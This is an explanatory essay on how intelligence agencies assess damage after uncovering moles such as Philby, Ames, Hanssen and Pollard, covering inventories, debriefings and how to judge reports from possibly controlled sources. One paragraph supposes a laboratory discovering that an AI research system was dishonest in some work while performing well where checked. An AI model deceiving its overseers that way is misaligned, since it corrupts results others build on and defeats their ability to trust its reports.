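# Intelligence damage assessments after the discovery of a double agent

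## What a damage assessment is and when agencies make one

A damage assessment is a formal review of what a compromise exposed, what it corrupted, and what the agency must now change or recheck. Agencies make one after a leak, a loss of documents, or the discovery that one of their own officers has been working for an opponent. The last kind is usually the hardest because the reviewers don't have a known text to work from, as they do with a leaked document. An officer who has spied for many years has read an unknown number of documents, heard conversations that nobody wrote down, and perhaps drafted some of the files the reviewers must rely on.

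Three such officers are Kim Philby of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service; Aldrich Ames of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA); and Robert Hanssen of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the lead agency for catching spies inside the United States. All three worked for Moscow while holding counterintelligence posts whose purpose was to detect and stop Moscow's spies.

### Moles and double agents

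The press uses the term "double agent" more loosely than professionals do, often for such people and sometimes for the people they betrayed. AFP's *Ex-CIA agent convicted of spying for Soviets dies in prison* (2026) describes Ames's victims as "a dozen double agents", meaning people who had secretly worked for the West against Moscow.

A mole, or penetration, is an officer inside an agency who secretly works for an opponent, as Philby, Ames and Hanssen did. A double agent, in the strict sense, is a spy who appears to work for one service while another directs what they say and do. F. M. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, an article the CIA once classified as secret, distinguishes a double agent, who is an agent of both services, from a penetration, who is normally on the target service's staff. By that test, several of the people Ames betrayed were also moles, because they were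 officers of the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, or the GRU, its military counterpart.

The Soviets once worried about this distinction too. Thomas Coffey, who reviewed two books on Philby for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015, recounts that Philby's wartime information looked too good to the Soviets, who began to wonder whether he was a double agent and the British were choosing what he told them.

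A mole can create double agents by telling the opponent who the mole's agency uses as secret sources. The opponent can arrest these sources, or leave them in place and turn them so that they keep reporting under its direction. It can also shut down the real sources and send the agency new volunteers whom it has controlled from the start.

Begoum lists turning and replacement among the usual origins of double agent cases. A service that detects an enemy agent may offer employment instead of prison, and the agent accepts under open or implied duress, seldom with a real change of loyalty. A "provocation agent" arrives claiming to want to switch sides and conceals that his own service sent him. In a slower variant, the "stake-out", a service recruits citizens who are likely to attract its opponent and waits for the opponent to approach them.

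A mole makes all of this easier. An agent doubled against his will may be able to secretly signal to his original service that he is under duress, as Begoum notes a number of captured agents did during the Second World War. A mole who knows the signals can reveal them, and one in the right position can also report whether the agency has started to doubt the source.

"Controlled source" is a broader term than "double agent" and covers any source whose reports the opponent chooses or writes, with or without the source's consent. In principle, the opponent could control a detected source without his knowledge by managing which papers reach his desk. Begoum thought unwitting double agents were extremely rare because the deception takes so much skill. The information the opponent passes through a controlled source is called feed material. It is often true, for reasons that make a damage assessment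 much harder than it first looks.

### Philby, Ames and Hanssen

Soviet intelligence recruited Philby in London in 1934, and he joined MI6 in July 1940. By Coffey's account, he took over the new section for Soviet counterintelligence in June 1944, headed the Istanbul station from 1947, and went to Washington in 1949 as liaison with the CIA and FBI. He came under suspicion in 1951, when two other Soviet spies in British service, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, defected. MI6 forced him out that July. Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, publicly cleared him in 1955, and MI6 later used him as an agent in Beirut. New evidence surfaced in late 1962. A former colleague obtained a signed confession, and within days Philby escaped to Moscow, where he lived for another 25 years.

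Ames spent 31 years at the CIA, most of them in the directorate that runs its spies. *Remembering Aldrich Ames and the Lives He Destroyed*, a former CIA officer's recollections in The Cipher Brief, dates his first offer to the Soviets to 16 April 1985. Ames, then a counterintelligence branch chief in the Soviet division, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified at least 11 CIA sources. Moscow paid him about $2.5 million over nine years. Investigators eventually matched his bank deposits to his authorised meetings with a Soviet official, and the FBI found a copy of a note to the Russians in his rubbish. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. He pleaded guilty that April, received a life sentence, and died in a Maryland prison on 5 January 2026, aged 84, according to Associated Press' *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames,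 who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (2026).

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for the GRU from 1979 to 1981, the KGB from 1985 to 1991, and the KGB's Russian successor from 1999 to 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, gives a detailed public account of the case. He gave away dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed, and thousands of pages on sensitive subjects, including American strategy for nuclear war. He hid his name from his handlers. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes, until information it received in late 2000 identified Hanssen. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence in 2002 and died in prison in 2023.

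A source who continues undisturbed after a mole has named him is not necessarily safe. In July 1993, Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and tried to give him summaries of double agent cases that the FBI was running against the GRU. The officer refused the package. Hanssen later explained that he had already betrayed those cases to the KGB and wanted to know why the GRU was still running them. If he was telling the truth, the GRU went on using these agents for at least a year and a half after the KGB had learned that they were false. Perhaps the KGB never passed the warning on, or perhaps someone saw an advantage in continuing to use them.

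### Secrets going out, tainted reports coming in

In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), John Deutch, the director of central intelligence and head of the CIA, divided the harm into three categories. Ames had caused the executions of sources, which blinded the United States to events inside the Soviet Union at a crucial time. He had revealed how the CIA sought intelligence and handled sources, which made its work harder in other countries. He had also enabled Moscow to send the United States selected information, known as feed material, through sources Moscow controlled.

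Outgoing harm is the more familiar kind, but cause and effect are hard to establish there too. Ames named the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov to Moscow in June 1985, and Hanssen named them again that October, so an assessor who looked at either spy alone would blame him for the whole loss. Philby betrayed British and American plans to infiltrate insurgents into Albania, and the infiltrators were lost, but Coffey thinks it very possible that such operations would have ended badly anyway, since similar ones failed elsewhere. Whatever the cause, the agency warns or rescues the sources it still can and changes the methods that the opponent now knows.

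To assess the harm done by a double agent's false reports, an agency has to review how its own past work used them. A raw report passes on what one source said. Analysts combine many raw reports with satellite pictures, intercepts and their own judgment to produce finished intelligence for consumers, who include officials, other analysts and military planners. By the time anyone learns that a source was under hostile control, his reports may have shaped a conclusion that no longer mentions him, and later work may rest on that conclusion. An agency can recall a report by formally withdrawing it and notifying everyone who received it, but a recall does not by itself correct the beliefs they formed or reverse the purchases they made because of the report.

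Reviewers cannot rely on accuracy alone to decide which of a source's reports to keep. Begoum explains that a service often passes "build-up" material first, because a later deception will be better received if the source has a high reputation. He adds that the Soviets would sacrifice valuable information for this purpose. Suppose that an honest source's checkable reports prove right nine times in ten, and that an opponent makes sure a controlled source does equally well. Then a run of confirmed reports, however long, does not change the odds that the source is honest. Other kinds of evidence would help, such as the earliest date on which the mole could have named the source.

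In the Ames case, Deutch reported that consumers of intelligence had received sensitive reports without learning that the CIA knew or suspected the sources were under Russian control. He called restoring credibility with those consumers his most urgent task.

According to the Associated Press, Ames told the court that spy wars were "a sideshow" with no real effect on national security, and he questioned how much leaders anywhere gained from networks of human spies. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, bad reports from such spies can have done little harm either. The only way to test his claim is to trace how particular reports affected particular decisions.

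### The hunt, the trial and the question of blame

The discovery of a mole sets off several inquiries, and people easily confuse them.

The search for the mole comes before the damage assessment. The CIA Inspector General, whose office investigates the agency's own conduct, defines a "molehunt" as an effort to determine whether there is a spy within the agency's ranks. It starts with unexplained losses and tries to trace them to a person. In 1985 and 1986 the CIA lost essentially all its Soviet sources, and its officers considered whether the cause was careless handling of the cases, a breach of the Moscow station or the agency's communications, or a mole. A task force of four began work in the autumn of 1986. The effort had almost stopped by 1990 and picked up again only in 1991, when two CIA and two FBI officers began pursuing it in earnest.

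A damage assessment, unlike a mole hunt, starts with a known person and examines everything that person could have harmed. It therefore can't begin until the hunt succeeds, and Ames spied for nine years before that happened. A hunt can also settle on the wrong person. In the search that led to Hanssen, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000.

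Prosecutors need proof of particular offences, which can be far less than a full history. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how the committee held back its inquiry to avoid endangering the case, expecting a trial to produce the most complete record. But Ames and his wife pleaded guilty, and the committee judged the agreed statement of facts given to the court to be far from a complete account. Meanwhile, the CIA's inspector general had confined his staff to background files and to people who would not be witnesses.

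On the other hand, the plea bargains obliged Ames and Hanssen to cooperate with their questioners, which a conviction after trial might not have done. The terms of a bargain can also limit what an agency learns. Coffey, drawing on Philby's biographer Ben Macintyre, notes that the immunity deal MI6 offered had Philby admit to spying only until 1949. This left out his years in Washington and let MI6 keep the Americans out of the arrangement.

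Inspectors general investigate who was to blame. The CIA inspector general's inquiry into Ames drew on interviews with more than 300 people and examined why his superiors had tolerated his drinking, sloppiness and sudden wealth. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reviewed more than 368,000 pages to investigate similar questions about the FBI and Hanssen. Most of what the public can read about the two men comes from these inquiries. They are a poor substitute for the damage assessments, because establishing that a supervisor missed signs such as a new Jaguar does not help determine which reports were false.

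In practice, a damage assessment can overlap with an inquiry into who was responsible. The Ames damage assessment also covered weaknesses in CIA management, and Deutch used it, together with a special inspector general's report, to decide on discipline for twelve officers, all but one of whom had already retired.

### Who conducts the assessment

Deutch's predecessor commissioned an independent group, the Damage Assessment Team (DAT), specifically for the Ames case. Richard Haver led the team, which was made up of analysts and operations officers from across the American intelligence agencies. The United States now has standing rules for damage assessments, set out in the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Damage Assessments* (ICD 732). The directive dates from 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*.

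Under ICD 732 an assessment is compulsory whenever an actual or suspected disclosure of classified intelligence may damage national security. It is optional after a loss, misuse, unauthorised access or unauthorised modification that could do harm. Who leads depends on how far the compromise reaches:

- If the information came from one agency and affects only that agency, its head conducts the assessment, after checking with the National Counterintelligence Executive that the damage really stops there.
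- If it touches more than one agency or department, there must be a community-wide assessment, which the Executive leads or facilitates and the affected agencies support.

Had the wider rule been in force, it would have covered all the moles described above, since each exposed the secrets of more than one agency. Michelle Van Cleave, who served as the Executive from 2003 to 2006, wrote in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2007) that a presidential directive of 2001 and a law of 2002 created the post because foreign services were exploiting gaps between American counterintelligence agencies.

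A directive from the Director of National Intelligence sets ten requirements for every damage assessment. The main ones are to identify what the compromise exposed, including sources and methods; describe its circumstances and duration; estimate the actual or potential damage; and report any foreign involvement, the institutional weaknesses that made the compromise possible, and the areas where more damage will follow unless someone acts. Affected agencies check the draft for factual accuracy, and their heads must carry out the final recommendations. The work must not unduly interfere with a criminal case. The directive distinguishes an assessment from an "equity review", which is a quicker inventory of what may have been lost and whose it was, without analysis or recommendations.

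None of the ten items mentions reports that an opponent may have planted. A conscientious team could include them in the estimate of damage to intelligence sources and activities, and the optional clause on modified intelligence comes close to covering them. But the rules deal mainly with leaked secrets, and a team could follow them exactly without re-examining any earlier conclusions.

Britain's public rules are much less detailed. Under HM Government's (2024) policy on security classifications, staff must report any compromise to their organisation's security team, which investigates according to internal policies. Damage is also relevant in criminal law, since most offences under the Official Secrets Act 1989 require a damaging disclosure. If the British agencies have a written procedure comparable to ICD 732, it does not appear to be public.

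Britain's closest equivalent to a publicly known damage assessment body was the Security Commission, which the prime minister set up in 1964 after the Profumo affair, a scandal involving the war minister. According to Barnett's *Security Commission*, its task was to investigate the circumstances of a known breach and any failure or neglect behind it, and to advise on changes. It did so after the conviction of Geoffrey Prime, who had passed secrets from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to the Soviet Union. In her statement in Hansard (1983), Margaret Thatcher described the damage as exceptionally grave, then discussed vetting, photocopiers and lie detectors. The government withheld the report's classified appendices. The Commission's inquiry examined how the breach happened, and any British assessment of how Prime's spying had affected past intelligence remained secret.

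An organisation can face the same problem even when no foreign power is involved. Suppose a laboratory has relied for a year on an AI system to run experiments, write code and draft findings, and other people have built on the results. Evidence then emerges that the system was dishonest or unreliable in some of that work. Its good record on the tasks that people checked may be little evidence of how it did on the others, and some of its conclusions will by now be part of other work that does not mention it. The laboratory now has a distrusted AI researcher and must decide which results to withdraw, which to repeat, and how much of the later work to review. It may have better logs than the CIA had on Ames, but there may be no handler in Moscow whose motives would explain which results went wrong.

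## Reconstructing what the spy saw and passed on

A damage assessment begins with an inventory of what the spy could have seen. On 10 March 1994, 17 days after Ames was arrested, CIA head James Woolsey ordered an assessment of the case in *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey re Damage Assessment* (Woolsey, 1994). Woolsey told Haver to work in two phases because Ames still faced prosecution. Haver would first list the classified information to which Ames "may have had access", in close coordination with the Justice Department. The full assessment would build on that list and follow "at an appropriate time".

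A team can compile much of its inventory of losses from personnel records, file registers and computer accounts, but to get far in working out what the losses meant, it has to question the accused and anyone who might testify against him. Ames's guilty plea in April 1994 removed most of the obstacle to those interviews.

Woolsey also told Haver to look beyond the lost human sources and, if the evidence warranted it, address the harm to people who had relied on intelligence from them. He expected that this might require help from other departments. He sent copies of the letter to the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Energy and several intelligence agencies. One went to Deutch, then deputy secretary of defence, who announced the findings the following year as Woolsey's successor.

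In the Hanssen case, the FBI put off the damage assessment until after the arrest. *Statement of FBI Director Louis J. Freeh* (February 2001) explains that an accurate assessment would have jeopardised the investigation. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs under William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, reports that Hanssen searched the FBI's computer records for his own name and for the places where he left packages. He also visited former colleagues, the last time nine days before his arrest. An assessor who called up the files he had used, or asked his colleagues what they had told him, might easily have alerted him. The FBI instead created a post for him at headquarters, where it could watch him.

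### Upper and lower bounds

An agency rarely learns exactly what a spy handed over, so it estimates a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is what the evidence proves he passed on, and the upper bound is everything he could have reached.

If an agency acts on the upper bound of what the spy may have passed on, it will pull out sources the opponent has never heard of and replace equipment that is still secure. Acting on the lower bound will leave people in place whom the opponent has already identified. Because that mistake can get a source killed, it seems reasonable to use something close to the upper bound when deciding whom to warn, even though a prosecutor can use only the lower one.

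The FBI started with an unusually good lower bound on what Hanssen had passed on, because it had obtained original Russian documents about him. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, Stefan Pluta, the FBI's case agent, counted 27 letters and 22 packages that Hanssen had sent or left for Moscow's officers. He also counted 26 computer diskettes and more than 6,000 pages of documents.

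Pluta's count began in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanssen Pleads Guilty to Spying*, Hanssen's lawyer revealed when he pleaded guilty in July 2001 that he had started spying in 1979, six years earlier than investigators had realised. In those years he had told the GRU that one of its own officers, whom the Americans called "Top Hat", was working for the United States. Top Hat was the highest-ranking Soviet military intelligence officer ever to spy for the West. Ames later named him too, and the Soviets executed him in 1986.

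Before Hanssen talked, an assessor who knew only about Ames would have dated the betrayal of Top Hat to 1985 at the earliest, when it had actually happened several years before. If a source kept reporting during a gap like this, the agency would treat several years of reports as safe even though the opponent could have been choosing their contents.

The upper bound can also be wrong, particularly if the assessors base it on the spy's job description. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs quotes a CIA inspector general's finding that Ames was surprised, when he signed on to a computer, to discover that he could read about double agent cases. He had no established need to know about them, so a list of what his duties entitled him to see would have left them out. An upper bound therefore has to cover whatever the spy could reach in practice.

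The opponent does not always learn everything a spy sends. Hanssen encrypted some of his diskettes so well that his handlers could not always open them. The Russians failed to collect packages he had left on several occasions in 1999 and 2000, and a GRU officer refused one in 1993. A careful agency will probably still treat all of this material as compromised unless it has recovered the package unopened.

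### Receipts, logs and missing records

Investigators use records to narrow the gap between the upper bound, which is everything the spy could have compromised, and the lower bound, which is what he is known to have compromised. If an agency logs every use of a file and the spy's name is absent, they can remove that file from the upper bound. If they find a document in the spy's car or the opponent's archive, they can add it to the lower bound. A document tied to him only by a receipt or a computer log usually falls between the two, because the record proves that he had it in front of him but not that he copied it.

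This reconstruction depends on someone having recorded what the spy accessed. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, Hanssen spent hours reading about Soviet espionage in the closed file room of the FBI's New York office while he was still on a criminal squad there. Nobody restricted or monitored his access, and he identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources. A later job in the Budget Unit gave him sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division, because the unit had to justify all of the division's spending to Congress. An assessor could not have worked out how much he had seen from his squad or job title.

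He learned other secrets at lunch, or by walking uninvited into meetings. For his 1993 approach to the GRU, he went to a section where he no longer worked and produced summaries of its double agent cases on a computer system he had set up himself. On another occasion he took a Top Secret volume about a programme for responding to nuclear attack, photographed it in the back seat of his car, and put it back, so a later check for missing documents would not have revealed that he had taken it.

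Hanssen sometimes looked carefully for the material his handlers would find most useful, but before other drops he grabbed whatever was nearest. The assessors therefore could not safely guess what he took from what Moscow would have wanted most.

The material Hanssen took from computers in 2000 is probably much easier to reconstruct than what he read on paper in 1979. From 1995 the FBI kept its case files in a system called Automated Case Support. Hanssen made thousands of searches in it for material he had no reason to see. The system could record who had viewed which files, but the FBI did not review those records unless someone had alleged wrongdoing. Once investigators suspected Hanssen, they could examine his computer use, and Freeh listed computer forensics among the methods that showed Hanssen had been taking FBI records.

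The same gaps had already frustrated the search for the mole. In late 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested its two best KGB sources, Motorin and Martynov, and formed a six-person task force to find out how they had been exposed. The task force could not determine who in the FBI had known about the two cases, because document controls were poor and people had shared information too freely. Damage assessors and mole hunters both need a list of who saw what. In 2003 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI often still could not produce one.

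### The Pollard assessment

Agencies seldom release their damage assessments, but the public can read at least part of the CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987). Jonathan Pollard was a civilian analyst in American naval intelligence who spied for Israel from June 1984 until his arrest in November 1985. He was closer to a mole, not a double agent, although Israel was an American ally.

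A committee that studied foreign deception wrote the assessment for the director of central intelligence. Naval intelligence and naval investigators wrote another at almost the same time. The drafters reported that the two studies agreed on their findings, with some differences of detail and emphasis. But the two teams had consulted each other closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

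The CIA study opens with Pollard's life, recruitment, meetings with his handlers, and arrest. It then lists what the Israelis asked for, what they did not ask for, and what they received. Separate chapters cover what Israel gained and what the United States lost, followed by conclusions and proposals for limiting the damage. The appendices include a chronology, annotated examples of the stolen documents, and security lessons.

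Separating Israel's gains from American losses made sense because a document could help Israel a great deal while doing the United States little harm, as a report on Syrian tanks might. A technical manual might reveal how the Americans identify foreign radio signals, whatever Israel did with it. Pollard handed over such a manual, and his handler told him that it allowed Israel to start trying to monitor a link between Moscow and Soviet advisers in Damascus. The assessors regarded the volume of stolen material as serious in itself, but they based their specific findings about damage on what Israel had gained and what the loss put at risk. Censors have blacked out most of those findings.

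Pollard pleaded guilty in June 1986 under an agreement that required him to cooperate, and officials from several agencies questioned him at length. They compared his answers with records of the documents he had signed for and gave him a series of polygraph tests. With his help, investigators identified about 800 published documents he had passed and estimated that he had also supplied 1,500 short intelligence messages.

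The figure for documents is more solid than the figure for messages. Pollard had to return many of the documents to government repositories, so the Israelis copied them in a Washington apartment and gave them back. Nothing was missing afterwards, but the receipts still showed what he had borrowed. The figure for messages seems to rest on his own statement that he supplied three daily summaries from mid-July 1984 until a few days before his arrest. Over about 490 days, that makes roughly 1,500 summaries.

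According to the assessment's own chronology, Pollard delivered nothing between a meeting in July 1984 and December of that year, which complicates this sum. He may have saved the back issues and handed them over later. If he supplied only summaries issued after his first large delivery, on 23 January 1985, the total would be closer to 900.

Other details of his story matched outside evidence. Pollard said he spent four or five hours carrying the material for that delivery to his car in five suitcases, and took it to the Israelis the next day. Government records show that he was on sick leave on the day of the delivery. A debriefer can check a detail like this without relying on the spy, though it doesn't prove what was in the suitcases.

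Israel probably had a much better inventory of Pollard's deliveries than the Americans, who had to reconstruct theirs from receipts and memory. Pollard recalled that Rafael Eitan, the senior Israeli in charge of the operation, went through a computerised list of the deliveries with him in the summer of 1985. Pollard believed that it contained everything he had provided up to then except one photograph. The FBI had better luck in the Hanssen case, where it obtained some of the other side's papers.

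The CIA assessors thought the polygraph tests "tended to confirm" that Pollard was cooperating in good faith. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in pulse, breathing and sweating, and at best indicates whether a person believes his answers. Pollard was trying to remember hundreds of documents, and the tests could not identify any he had forgotten.

He also had a history of making things up. In 1980 he had admitted lying to the Navy about personal and professional connections with South Africa, and he had falsely claimed a "provisional" master's degree. The assessors warned in a footnote that his claims about his value to Israel were probably somewhat distorted. They also suspected that he exaggerated how independently he had worked.

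Pollard said the Israelis had never asked for American military plans or capabilities, and had never asked him to slant his own analysis in their favour. If true, this rules out a good deal of possible damage. But Pollard was trying to present his spying as help for a beleaguered friend, and these claims suited that purpose. The document receipts could support his account of what he took, but could not show what his handlers had asked for in private.

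### Paying for the spy's own account

When records don't fully show what a spy saw and passed on, an agency has to ask the spy, and it usually has to offer something in return. In the Department of Justice's *Thompson Statement Regarding Hanssen Guilty Plea* (2001), Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson explained that the government gave up the death penalty for Hanssen so that it could assess the full scope of his spying. He said the government could not have done so if it had sought and obtained a death sentence. The deal also gave Hanssen's wife part of his pension.

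*Accused FBI spy Hanssen cuts deal* (Bendavid, 2001) reports that officials hoped to learn from Hanssen which systems and technologies were now vulnerable, and whether the Russians had planted some of the information that the United States had collected over the years. A plea would also spare the agencies a trial that could expose their failings and let the defence use classified information. Bendavid cited the precedent of Ames, who agreed to cooperate and whose wife received a relatively lenient sentence of 63 months.

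The bargain gives the spy a reason to talk, but it is hard to enforce. The government can generally show that he left something out only if it already knows about it, and then it needs his confession less. Hanssen's lawyer, Plato Cacheris, told reporters that the government could technically abandon the agreement and seek the death penalty if Hanssen held back, but was very unlikely to do so (CNN, 2001).

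Pollard broke his plea agreement by giving a newspaper interview, without the required approval of the text, in which he described some of the intelligence he had passed. His prosecutors had agreed not to request a life sentence, but the judge imposed one. The CIA assessors thought the main reason was probably the gravity of the crime, and that the breach of the agreement was likely another.

Debriefers can roughly estimate how much a spy is leaving out by holding back part of what they know. Suppose they can prove, from records he doesn't know exist, that he passed 200 particular documents. He then lists 800 documents from memory, including 160 of the 200, or 80 per cent of those they can check. If he is equally forthcoming about the rest, the true total is about 1,000, by the same arithmetic ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

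The estimate of 1,000 assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the spy is equally forthcoming about the rest. If he wants to hide something, he will hide what he thinks nobody can prove. He may also best remember the documents that left the clearest traces. In either case, the real total would be higher. Accurate reports from a controlled source present the same problem.

### Hanssen's debriefings

Interrogators questioned Hanssen for about 200 hours over 75 days. Masters reports in *Hanssen Sentenced to Life in Spy Case* that he also took two polygraph tests. When the judge sentenced him in May 2002, the agencies still disagreed about how much he had told them.

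AccessWDUN's *FBI spy Hanssen sentenced to life* (2002) quotes from papers the government filed in court that week. The CIA was displeased by Hanssen's claims to have a poor memory, and the Justice Department's inspector general found his answers often "contradictory, inconsistent or illogical". But FBI investigators thought he had met the terms of his plea agreement. What he told them matched their independent findings, and some of it was new to them and damaging to himself. Masters reported that Webster's commission was also satisfied.

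The FBI's argument from matching evidence is weakened by how much of that evidence Hanssen and his lawyers could see before the long debriefings began. Pluta's affidavit had already set out much of the case against him, including counts of his letters and packages. If his account agreed with those facts, that would show only that he avoided contradicting what he knew the FBI had. A match with evidence the FBI had kept to itself would be much stronger evidence that he was telling the truth, but the published extracts don't show which matches were of that kind.

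His admission about 1979 is better evidence of candour, because it concerned crimes the authorities had not known about. But he may have expected those crimes to come out anyway, which would make the admission weaker evidence than it seems. His wife had caught him with a message from the GRU in 1981 and was cooperating with investigators to keep the pension, and he had told a priest and a lawyer about his spying.

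Some of Hanssen's answers about motive look false. He said guilt had made him stop spying in December 1991. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General was sceptical, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew a new mole hunt had begun. He denied approaching the GRU for money in 1993, but he had asked his mother for $10,000 the same day. Crime Library's *Robert Philip Hanssen*, a popular account, quotes a government complaint that his cooperation was "problematic" on his finances, his motives and the significance of his espionage.

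His lies about motive matter mainly because they make his other answers less believable. The CIA's complaint about his memory bears more directly on the list of stolen documents. The government suspected that his "poor memory" was a way to avoid questions or hide part of what he had done. But he had made more than forty deliveries over 22 years, sometimes handing over whatever was nearest to hand, and could have honestly forgotten many of them. Where no record survived, the debriefers had no reliable way to tell whether he had forgotten something or was hiding it.

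One large gap has a plausible explanation. The KGB's file on Hanssen stopped abruptly after 1991, as Time reported before the plea, and investigators hoped he would tell them what came next. He said that he had broken off contact and, apart from the failed approach in 1993, had not returned until 1999. Moscow protested to Washington about that approach, apparently believing that the Americans had sent him as a provocation. The protest supports his account only modestly, because the GRU may not have known who was working for its sister service.

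Prosecutors kept to the agreement despite their concerns that he had lied. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Spy Contrite, Gets Life Sentence* reported that officials were still assessing the damage on the day he was sentenced.

### The British confessions

The British had far less time with Philby. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes files that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, released in January 2025. The files concern five Cambridge graduates whom the Soviets recruited in the 1930s: Philby, Burgess, Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross.

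Nicholas Elliott, an MI6 officer and old friend of Philby, confronted him in Beirut in 1963. On 11 January Philby arrived "sober and cheerful" with an unfinished typed statement. He promised to write the rest before Elliott left, and they arranged to meet in the men's toilets during dinner that evening so he could hand it over unseen. Philby fled to Moscow within days of confessing.

Philby's statement covers the years from 1932 to 1940. He joined MI6 in July 1940, so the statement ends almost exactly where an assessment of the damage to MI6 would need to begin. It settled that he had been a Soviet agent, which new evidence from 1962 had already indicated, but it was nearly useless for working out which MI6 secrets he had passed on.

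In conversation, Philby went further and told Elliott that he had spied from 1934 to 1946. He gave no meaningful explanation for stopping, and in fact he had continued. The false end date left out his postings to Istanbul and Washington. The immunity deal used a later date, 1949, which still left out Washington.

Philby did let slip one important fact, that he had told the Russians about Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey who had secretly offered to defect to Britain. Soviet agents seized Volkov and his wife, and both were executed in Moscow. MI6 could compare Philby's admission with its own records of Volkov's offer and of who had known about it. It could also reread his earlier denials, including those in the 89-page transcript of his interrogation by the barrister Helenus Milmo in December 1951. Philby had confessed nothing to Milmo but often could not answer his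 questions. However, MI6 could no longer question Philby about the contradictions.

The MI5 officer Arthur Martin obtained two more confessions the following year. On 16 February 1964, in Ohio, Cairncross admitted that Soviet intelligence had recruited him in 1936, soon after he joined the Foreign Office. He described his first encounters with Maclean, Burgess and Philby, and his work on decrypted messages at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Foreign Office and Bletchley Park records could help establish what he had access to in each job, but they were much less likely to show what he had copied more than twenty years before.

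On 23 April Martin visited Blunt, an art historian who had served in MI5 during the war and now looked after the Queen's pictures. Martin told him that Cairncross had confessed, and gave him an absolute assurance that no action would follow if he told the truth. Blunt asked for five minutes to wrestle with his conscience. He poured himself a drink, stood at the window, and confessed.

Martin now had statements from two members of the group and could compare what each said about the others. But Dunton explains that the five had operated independently to a significant degree, so one man could confirm only the parts of another's account that he had witnessed. Martin believed that Blunt was still holding something back. Blunt's immunity depended on his telling the truth, but MI5 could hardly enforce that condition without first finding out what he had omitted.

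## Deciding which sources were controlled and which reports were true

Once assessors have a list of the sources a mole may have named, they must decide how much of those sources' reporting is still usable. CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a memo about a January meeting between the DAT and military intelligence officers, describes how the DAT would do this in the Ames case. It would review case files and reports from the sources Ames had compromised and try to determine whether Moscow had adulterated anything they sent after they were compromised, so the date of each compromise mattered.

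The DAT reviewed the CIA's Soviet sources from the mid-1980s onward and sorted them by how likely it was that Moscow had known about them:

- **Sources whom Ames admitted betraying, but who had kept reporting.** The DAT treated their reports as suspect, while accepting that some were probably genuine.
- **Sources whom Ames may have exposed.** The DAT suspected that he had named them, or that his spying had helped Moscow to identify them. Whether they were honest was the most disputed question in the review.
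- **Sources whom neither Ames nor Moscow had apparently uncovered.** The DAT considered their reports credible, with some concern that Moscow had found these people too.

To conclude that a source was under control, an assessor has to believe both that Moscow identified him and that it then took over his reporting. If Ames had admitted naming someone, his confession settled the first point. If that person had then stayed free and kept reporting while the KGB arrested others Ames had named, control was the obvious explanation. If Ames had only possibly exposed someone, both points were in doubt. As an invented example, if there was a 50 per cent chance that Moscow had identified such a source and a 60 per cent chance that it would then have controlled him, the chance that he was controlled would be 30 per cent. An assessor could not ignore that risk, but it would not justify discarding years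 of his reporting.

The people who knew these cases best also had reasons to defend them. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, quotes Paul Redmond, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, who recalled that officers refused to believe that an opponent could control their own sources, particularly when promotions were involved. Of 95 reports that the CIA had sent out without proper warnings, 60 came from sources it only suspected were controlled, according to Risen, in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*.

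The DAT's sorting was also weak because it depended largely on what Ames had exposed. Nobody could have corrected this in 1995, because Hanssen, who had identified dozens of human sources to Moscow, was still working undiscovered at the FBI. Moscow may have learned from him about some of the sources the DAT considered safe. Others may have been compromised years earlier than the DAT thought, as Top Hat was. If the CIA sorted its sources again after Hanssen's arrest, it does not appear to have published the results.

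Whether the CIA could have begun this work before it caught Ames is disputed. William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey, who had led the agency in those years, protested in 1995 that they could not have known the sources were controlled until they understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986. Powers, in *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, thought this fair on its face, but added that it is elementary in intelligence work that "when spies are rolled up, the other side is in control."

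Powers's rule is too strong. A wave of arrests proves that the opponent had found the people it arrested, but it is weaker evidence about those still free. But when an agency has lost nearly all its sources in one country, it should ask why the remaining few have been spared, and the CIA could ask that without knowing who the mole was.

### Why accurate reports are weak evidence

A controlled source can also build a good record, because deception often relies on true reports. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, defines deception to include "true but tailored information". Bruce worked on foreign deception at the CIA for much of his career.

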